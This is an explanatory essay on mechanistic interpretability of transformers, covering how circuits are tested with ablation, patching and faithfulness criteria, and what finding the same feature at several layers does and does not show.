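# What cross-layer replication adds to the evidence for a neural network circuit

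## Layers, features and circuits in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. One of the field's main products is the circuit, a claim that certain parts of a network, through certain connections, together produce a particular behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has many layers in sequence, so a researcher who finds a pattern at one layer will often repeat the analysis at another layer of the same model. If the pattern turns up again, the researcher cites it as further support for the circuit. How much support it gives depends on what layers do and how they pass information along.

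### One token's way through the network

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Its first step is to look up each token in a table that holds one vector, a long list of numbers, per token. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, in two instalments, first from an attention block and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update in a form equivalent to

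h(L) = h(L−1) + a(L) + m(L)

where h(L) is the vector at one position after layer L, a(L) is what the attention block adds and m(L) is what the MLP adds. (Each block in fact reads a rescaled copy of the stream, which the equation leaves out.) Over the full depth of the network, the final vector is the first one plus everything that any layer has added at that position. Nothing drops out of the sum by itself: what layer 5 added is still there at layer 20, unless some layer in between has added its opposite.

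An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At the position of "is", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position so far, scales the results, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position, and the values carry the information it takes. The head averages the values using the weights, and another matrix maps the result back to the size of the stream. If "France" gets a weight of 0.9, the head adds to the stream at "is" mostly what its value matrix extracts from the stream at "France".

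The MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the stream after the attention block has added its output, multiplies it by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The MLP adds each neuron's output vector to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

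After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at layer 10 or layer 20 to get a provisional ranking of next tokens. This technique, called the logit lens, is based on the view, described by Rai and colleagues, that each layer refines a draft of the prediction.

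### Features, neurons and learned dictionaries

A feature, as Rai and colleagues define it, is a property of the input that a person can understand and that the model's activations encode. The token "dog" may bring with it "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually take each feature to be a direction in the space of activations. In the additive model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, an activation vector is a weighted sum,

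h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is the value of that feature on the present input. To read off the value of one feature, one can take the dot product of h with its direction. With directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, this gives exactly the right answer. But a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, a condition called superposition, some directions must overlap and the readings interfere. Say the directions for "pet" and "written in French" have a dot product of 0.1, and "written in French" has the value 5. The reading for "pet" then comes out at 0.5 on a French text with no pet in it. An error of that size does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

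Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to find features by looking at neurons one at a time. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if each neuron in an image classifier instead fired for only one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Superposition is one possible reason for polysemantic neurons, because a model with more features than neurons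 has to use some neurons for several features. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neuron axes.

Since the directions do not come labelled, researchers try to learn them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small auxiliary network. To train one, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the activation vector x at one place, for instance the residual stream after layer 16. The SAE's encoder turns x into a long list of non-negative numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, usually many more of them than x has dimensions. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where each d is a learned direction. In the simplest version, training minimises

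‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

with x̂ for the rebuilt vector and the directions d held to a fixed length. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the list, so that only a few entries end up active on any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Each entry in this learned dictionary is a latent. A researcher looks at the passages on which a latent is most active and gives it a label, such as "mentions France". The label is a guess about a feature. A description can fit a latent well although the network makes no use of it, as Shi and colleagues note, and an SAE may also split one feature of the network into several latents. (Usage varies: Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer "feature" for the dictionary entries themselves.)

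Researchers usually train an SAE on one layer at a time. The dictionaries for layers 16 and 22 come from separate training runs, so latent 4,051 in one does not correspond to latent 4,051 in the other. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, a single dictionary trained on all layers at once. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

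In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the dispute over whether learned dictionaries are needed, arguing that a network's own neurons are legible units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped build the earlier case against neurons. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He adds that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher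 Who Helped Prove AI*, he objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it.

Nanda's first objection partly applies to the most striking comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, whereas the 2023 project had explained only 1.7% of all the model's neurons. The 2023 project required an explanation to predict the neuron's activation to a set accuracy, so part of the gap comes from the change of criterion. But other work also supports the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that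 MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if neurons are the right units for analysing the MLP, the residual stream is a separate question. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons. If so, studying the stream would still require a method for finding directions in it.

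### Ablation and patching on one prompt

A latent's label describes when it is active. To find out whether the output depends on the latent, a researcher has to change it and measure the effect. A common measure is the logit difference between two answers, here logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). Under softmax, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome". A change that raises both logits equally, such as one that favours all city names alike, doesn't affect the difference, so the measure reflects only the choice between the two countries.

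Ablation removes part of a model to measure its effect. To ablate an attention head, one replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The choice matters because zeros can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, while an average keeps whatever the head contributes on every prompt and removes only what is particular to this one. To ablate a latent, one subtracts its contribution, the activation z times the direction d, from the residual stream and runs the later layers on what is left. If removing the "mentions France" latent lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.5, its measured effect on that prompt is 1.5.

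In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran a much larger ablation. On each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert MLPs (the model uses only some of these for any one token). The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%. Its predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on the strong activations, although an average over all text could hide a behaviour that depends on weak ones. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

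Activation patching replaces a part's output instead of removing it. It needs a second prompt that differs from the first only in the point of interest, such as "The capital of Italy is". Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the France prompt and −3 on the Italy prompt. The researcher runs the France prompt and stores its activations, then reruns the Italy prompt with one activation, such as the output of one head at the last position, replaced by its stored value from the France run. The model computes everything downstream as usual. If the logit difference is now 0.5, patching this one head has recovered 3.5 of the 7 points between the two runs, or half, so the head evidently carries information about which country is in the prompt.

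Patching can also go the other way, from the Italy prompt into the France prompt, to measure how much it damages the answer. The two directions can give different results. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one may recover much of the answer, while corrupting either one may do little damage because the other is still intact. The location of the patch also matters, because patching a head's output transfers only what that head adds, whereas patching the residual stream transfers everything the layers up to that point have added at that position.

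### Nodes and edges

Patching and ablation identify parts that matter, and a circuit also includes the connections between them. In the original definition, every feature in the model is a node, and a weighted edge joins two features when one feeds into the other. A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a specific behaviour. Rai and colleagues explain that later research widened the definition to allow the outputs of whole heads and MLPs as nodes too.

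The induction circuit, for example, continues a sequence that has appeared before. In a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later arrives at "Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". An attention head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, records in the residual stream at "urs" that "D" came just before. A head in a later layer, at the second "D", reads this information and makes "urs" a more likely prediction. The two heads are the circuit's nodes, and the edge between them is the information that the first head writes and the second reads.

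Circuits of dictionary entries look much the same but have more nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They traced three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through entries that promote the word's first letter to entries that promote "DAG". The number on each edge in their graphs is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Such a graph has to pass tests before it counts as an account of the behaviour.

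In an invented example, a researcher studies how a 32-layer model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome". The SAE for layer 22 has a latent that is active when the text mentions France. Ablating it on 200 variants of the prompt lowers the logit difference by 1.5 on average, and lowers it on nearly all of them. The SAE for layer 16 has a latent that seems to mean the same thing, but the researcher tests it on only twelve prompts. The average drop is 0.2, and on four of the twelve the logit difference goes up. The researcher reports that the feature replicates across layers and offers this as evidence for a circuit. How much the layer 16 result should add to confidence in the circuit depends on what explains it. The latent at layer 16 may be a step in the computation that leads to the one at layer 22. It could also be the same vector, already in the residual stream and measured twice, or the drop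 of 0.2 could vanish with twelve other prompts.

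## What counts as evidence for a circuit

Anyone who claims to have found a circuit makes four claims: that certain components take part in a behaviour, that certain connections join them, that together they perform a particular function, and that they do so over some range of inputs. In the invented example, the components are the latents at layers 16 and 22, and the connection would run from the first to the second. Their function is to represent that the text concerns France, and the range might be all questions about capital cities. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, both latents could affect the answer without the earlier one influencing the later one. The circuit could also work for "The capital of France is" but fail for "The French parliament sits in".

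The label "mentions France" is evidence about a latent's function, and that evidence is stronger if the latent stays inactive on passages about Italy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, while evidence for a circuit has to show how components affect one another.

If ablating a component lowers the logit difference, the component is to some degree necessary on the test prompts. To test whether the proposed circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, researchers run it with everything else in the model set to reference values. Neither experiment isolates a connection between components. Testing the edge between the two latents requires changing only the input that the later latent receives from the earlier one, while leaving the earlier one's other effects intact.

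A claim about a component's function also needs a check for specificity, because the component may matter for questions about France only because it matters for every kind of text. To test range, researchers should use prompts that played no part in choosing the components. The latents with the largest effects on one set of prompts rank highest partly by chance, so their effects will tend to shrink on new prompts.

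By these standards, the average drop of 1.5 at layer 22 is good evidence for one component. An equally strong result at layer 16 would be good evidence for a second component, but it would not test whether the two are connected.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Three widely used criteria for circuits come from a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

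The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads promote the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, the subject "John". Negative name movers push against the right answer, and backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Researchers found such early circuits by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ablated or patched one component after another and traced the effects back from the output.

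To state the criteria, let s(M) be the full model's average score on the task, here the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Let s(C) be the average score when only the circuit C runs normally and every other head outputs a reference value. Faithfulness is then the gap

|s(M) − s(C)|

which is zero for a perfect circuit. (Some researchers report the ratio s(C)/s(M) instead, in which case 1 is perfect.) An average can hide failures. A circuit that scores 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half has a gap of zero. If one takes the absolute difference on each prompt first and averages afterwards, the gap is 2.

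A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that do the same job as the parts it includes. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer, and the circuit contains only one of them. It passes the test of faithfulness. But if one ablates that head, the circuit fails while the full model carries on with the other head. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of components in the circuit,

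|s(C∖K) − s(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K ablated". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers have to search or sample.

Minimality is the requirement that no component be superfluous. For each component v there should be some set K for which

|s(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − s(C∖K)|

is large, so that removing v makes a difference once K has gone. This allows for redundancy. Neither of the two interchangeable heads has any effect when ablated alone, but each has a large effect after the other has gone, so both belong in the circuit.

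Wang and colleagues concluded that all three criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to remaining gaps. Later work showed that the range of inputs was a weakness. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs, and a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, in which different sentence templates produced different circuits.

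Faithfulness scores are hard to interpret. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) quote a score of 0.2 for the indirect-object circuit and say its significance is unclear without a reference point. Interpreting it requires knowing how other subgraphs of the same model score. (A different Shi and colleagues wrote on superposition.)

### Comparing circuits with random subgraphs

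Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are synthetic circuits, made with a compiler called Tracr that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the true circuit. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are x. The other four circuits come from earlier studies of trained models: the indirect-object circuit, the induction circuit in a two-layer model, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit in a four-layer model. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

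They define a circuit by its edges. When they run one, every edge outside it carries a value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same kind of sentence with different names. (For the induction circuit, the edges carry zeros.) The three strict tests are these:

- **Equivalence.** Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's on one prompt. The null hypothesis is that |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1, so the circuit should beat the model on 40 to 60% of prompts.
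- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit has gone, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the remainder still does better on the prompts that the full model finds easy, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** For each edge e, they compute δ(e, C), the average of |s(C) − s(C without e)| over the prompts. They compare it with the effect of removing an edge from a random path that they have added to the circuit and assume to be useless. The null hypothesis is that e matters more than 90% of such added edges. A single edge that clearly falls short makes the circuit non-minimal.

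The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit behaves as an ideal circuit would, and a circuit passes unless the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Passing is therefore easy when there are few data. With twelve prompts, a circuit that did worse than the model on ten of them would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often flawed circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

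The results were as follows, with the percentage of prompts on which the circuit beat the model in brackets.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (synthetic) | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion (synthetic) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail | fail |
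| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text classifies the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than the added ones. The equivalence results may also look worse than they are, because the test counts only how often the circuit scores lower than the model. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail as badly as one that couldn't do the task at all.

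Shi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests, which compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. For sufficiency, they drew 100 random circuits of a given size and tested whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits drawn this way. At their significance level, the candidate had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% the size of their models. The circuits from trained models are therefore far from arbitrary subgraphs, though none passes all three strict tests.

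Some circuits are also larger than necessary. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, or about half from the greater-than circuit, reduces faithfulness only slightly.

The other lenient test concerns necessity. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit was no longer distinctly more damaging. Oddly, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing every edge in the model with corrupted values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it, especially when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

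### Components that serve many tasks

A random subgraph is a fairly weak baseline, because a component that the model needs for everything will beat it on any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks with one another in five models of two to four billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

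For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every unit and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The circuit for the task, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They then measured

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the common set. They did all this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units and once with individual MLP neurons. With heads and blocks, median reuse was 88.6% under one method of estimating importance and 78.4% under another. With neurons, it was about 4% under both.

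High reuse did not guarantee that a circuit mattered. Removing any large set of components harms a model, so Li and Subramani compared each ablation with that of a random set R, drawn from outside the circuit and with the same number of units of each type:

necessity = [accuracy without R − accuracy without S] / accuracy of the intact model

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 80% without R and 35% without S, necessity is 0.5. The Boolean logic circuits had high reuse of heads and blocks but low necessity. A component can therefore appear on many prompts even if the task depends little on it. The same caution applies to a feature that appears at many layers.

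The specificity gap for a task is the fall in accuracy when that task's own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when the circuit for each of the other five tasks is ablated instead. For circuits of heads and blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method and 5.4 under the other, so ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. For neuron circuits, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, although ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task had no effect on that task.

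Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks. This could reflect a fault of the method, since an MLP block is a coarse unit that may contain thousands of unrelated functions. Li and Subramani also raise the possibility that models build general-purpose parts and reuse them, which would make the overlap a fact about the model. Either way, showing that a task needs an MLP block does little to explain how the model performs that particular task.

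SAE latents are finer units than blocks, but in a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of latents were only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt than circuits of neurons. The two kinds of circuit were about equally specific, with a gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Testing the invented "mentions France" latent on the 200 variants of the prompt therefore gives better evidence than testing it on any single prompt, however large the effect on that prompt.

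The choice of method affected which units were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found by the method with the higher reuse, overlapped by 0.56 on average.

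### How many heads a larger model needs

Even a circuit with a specific job may need many components. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. The prompt lists short sentences with made-up labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. In their account, about twenty of the model's 1,152 attention heads write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety reader heads look up the labels whose class matches the new sentence. Some two dozen other heads, called brakes, push the model away from answering with whichever label came last.

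They scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. To test the circuit, they kept the named heads and replaced every other head's output at the final position of the prompt. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads out the stored labels, not how it stores them. With 79 named heads kept, the margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 on prompts with one kind of made-up label and from 1.14 to 0.67 on prompts with another. With a random set of about the same size kept instead, it fell to −0.10 and 0.16, respectively.

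Screening on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added another 110 heads. The resulting set of 189 heads kept the whole behaviour. On the made-up labels, its margin was 0.89 and 1.26 above the intact model's, because many of the heads outside the set reduce the margin. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The larger set is sufficient for the right answer, but by the formula |s(M) − s(C)| it is less faithful than the smaller one, because its score is further from the intact model's.

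The 189 heads are 16% of Qwen3-4B's heads, a similar share to the indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads are 18% of those in GPT-2 small. The comparison is rough because the tasks and tests differ.

Ablating the most important head alone lowers the margin by only 0.14. Ablating twenty reader heads together lowers it by 0.74 on prompts not used to select them, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. Gao and Gao explain the small effect of single heads by noting that no head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional test of minimality, which can show that a head becomes necessary once others are removed. A small effect from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

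Their results also depend heavily on the replacement values. When they used average outputs over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. When they used averages over closely matched prompts, the test distinguished good sets from bad ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a starker example, where zero ablation and resampling (replacement with activations from other prompts) gave completely different results for the same neurons. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement values.

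### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit does well on all of these measures, a quite different circuit might do just as well. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that computed Boolean functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour with zero error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and more than one algorithm that perfectly matched the network's internal computation. Perfect scores on the usual criteria therefore did not identify a unique mechanism.

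This may not carry over to language models, which are far larger and learn from natural text. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested something similar in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They prepared three separate sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

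They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges of the model and removes each edge e for which

KL(p_full ‖ p_circuit without e) < τ

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is a fixed threshold. The circuits differed a good deal, and in the largest model, pairs of circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366 in their edges. A researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

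But two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Despite such differences, circuits from the same band performed almost equally well on each other's prompts, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of that on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Their measure is

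transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

If the added edges did something special for one band, the value would be well below 1. It was 0.97 in the largest model, and the lowest value was 0.81, in the smallest model. In the four larger models, edges present in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. Most of the differences between circuits therefore come from ACDC selecting among interchangeable routes.

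The usual way of scoring circuits obscures this because it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the algorithm rejected. The common core of the largest model scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy under this test than when only its selected connections were kept. The usual test can therefore support a claim about components, but not about the connections between them.

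Two kinds of test therefore provide a reply to the argument from non-uniqueness. Edge-level tests expose circuits that succeed only with the help of unselected connections, and transfer tests show which of the remaining differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. To check that their tests can detect a real difference, they applied them to small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found two distinct circuits.

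This reply is limited because it rests mainly on one copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated heads and MLP blocks as single units, so two circuits that use the same head could still rely on different features inside it. The evidence is strongest for the claim about roles. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads belonged to the common core, although the edges around them changed from one extraction to the next. Transfer tests do less to resolve the other problem that Méloux and colleagues found, that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Circuits that work equally well on each other's prompts may share a mechanism, but researchers can still disagree about what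 that mechanism computes.

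## What it means to find the same feature at another layer

In the invented example, the latents at layers 16 and 22 both have the label "mentions France", and the researcher calls them the same feature. This could mean at least five things. The residual stream may have carried the feature unchanged from layer 16 to layer 22 (persistence). A layer in between may have transformed it into a related feature, such as "the answer is a French city". Later layers may have computed the same property again from other words in the text. A later layer may contain a backup that acts only when the first copy fails. Or the two layers may be organised similarly, for example into the same clusters of latents, without sharing any feature.

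### The arithmetic of persistence

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a feature can reach a later layer without further computation. Take a fixed direction w of length one, and call its dot product with the stream the reading. For an earlier layer A and a later layer B,

w·h(B) = w·h(A) + Σ w·[a(L) + m(L)]

where the sum runs over every layer L from A+1 to B. The reading at B is the reading at A plus whatever those layers wrote along w.

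Suppose the reading is 5.0 at layer 10. Layer 11 adds 0.2 along w and layer 12 subtracts 0.1, so the reading at layer 12 is 5.1. A researcher who measures layers 10 and 12 finds the feature twice, at almost the same strength, although neither layer 11 nor layer 12 recomputed it. The small changes could be interference from outputs for other features.

Two similar readings do not prove persistence, though. If layer 11 wrote −5.0 and layer 12 wrote +5.1, the reading at layer 12 would again be 5.1, but layer 12 would have supplied all of it. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by recording what each layer writes during an ordinary run of the model.

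Some cases differ only under an intervention. The table gives invented figures for the effect of removing the 5.0 from the stream just after layer 10 and running layers 11 and 12 on what is left.

| What layers 11 and 12 do | Reading at layer 10 | Their writes along w | Reading at layer 12 | Reading at layer 12 after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature alone (persistence) | 5.0 | +0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
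| Amplify the copy they receive | 5.0 | +5.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Compute the property again | 5.0 | +5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Act as a backup | 5.0 | +0.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

On an ordinary run, amplifying a feature looks the same as computing it a second time, and a feature that only persists looks the same as one that also has a backup. Removing the feature at the earlier layer distinguishes the two cases in each pair.

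An unchanged reading can also lose influence at later layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average length of the residual stream in the Pythia models increases across layers. Since each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, a reading of 5 in a vector of length 100 has about half the weight it has in one of length 50.

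### An example of each relation

A feature for panic in GPT-2 small probably persists across layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured the activations of latents from separately trained SAEs on 10 million tokens of text. The panic latent at layer 0 has a counterpart at each layer up to layer 5, and the activations of counterparts in adjacent layers correlate at 0.97 to 0.99. The residual stream probably carries the feature forward, but correlations this high would also arise if a layer erased the feature and wrote it back. Ruling that out would require checking what each layer writes to the residual stream.

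The same model has a latent at layer 2 that is active on the word "evidence" in court cases, in economics and in scientific data. A related latent at layer 4 is active only on evidence in court. This is transformation, and it makes the overlap between the two latents asymmetric. Say the general latent is active on 100 tokens and the court latent on 20 of those. The general latent is then active on 100% of the tokens where the court latent is, but the court latent is active on only 20% of the tokens where the general one is. Balcells and colleagues call these two figures necessity and sufficiency. With persistence, both would be close to 100%. They also found latents that resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 latents are, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names.

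A second, separate computation is harder to document. Given the text "At the Stade de France, the crowd sang the Marseillaise", an attention head could copy the information that the text is about France from the word "France", and a later MLP could derive it again from the name of the anthem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* why something similar might be common. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, two neighbouring layers can each do part of the same step, almost as if in parallel. They found features whose strength builds up gradually over several layers, but they point out that one layer could also produce such a feature and the next amplify it, which is the ambiguity in the table. In the Marseillaise example, one would test this by removing the first copy, or replacing the word "France",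 and checking whether the later MLP still writes along w.

Unlike a second computation, a backup does not make a large write on an ordinary run, so only ablating the first copy reveals it. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, for example, ablating the name movers reveals the backup heads.

Layers can also be alike only in their organisation. For example, the latents at layer 3 might form three clusters, for number words, colour words and place names, while those at layer 20 form three clusters for predicting that the next word will be a number, a colour or a place. Diagrams of the two layers would look much the same, but a layer 3 latent would be active on the word "red" and the corresponding layer 20 latent on the word before it, so the two would seldom be active on the same token. Measures of overall geometry can mislead in the same way. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse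 Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations and overall scale. A high value means that two layers arrange the same inputs similarly, but it doesn't match any direction at one layer to a direction at the other. A researcher needs at least one matched pair to claim a common feature.

### Matching latents by direction

Because separately trained SAEs number their latents differently, researchers need some rule for pairing them. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compare the latents' decoder directions. They take a latent in the residual stream after layer L and search the SAE for the previous layer's stream for the direction with the highest cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one). They do the same with SAEs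 trained on the attention output and the MLP output of layer L. This gives three scores, s(R) for the earlier stream, s(A) for attention and s(M) for the MLP, which they interpret as follows:

- If only s(R) is high, the feature probably came through the stream.
- If s(R) is high and so is s(M) or s(A), the layer probably processed an existing feature.
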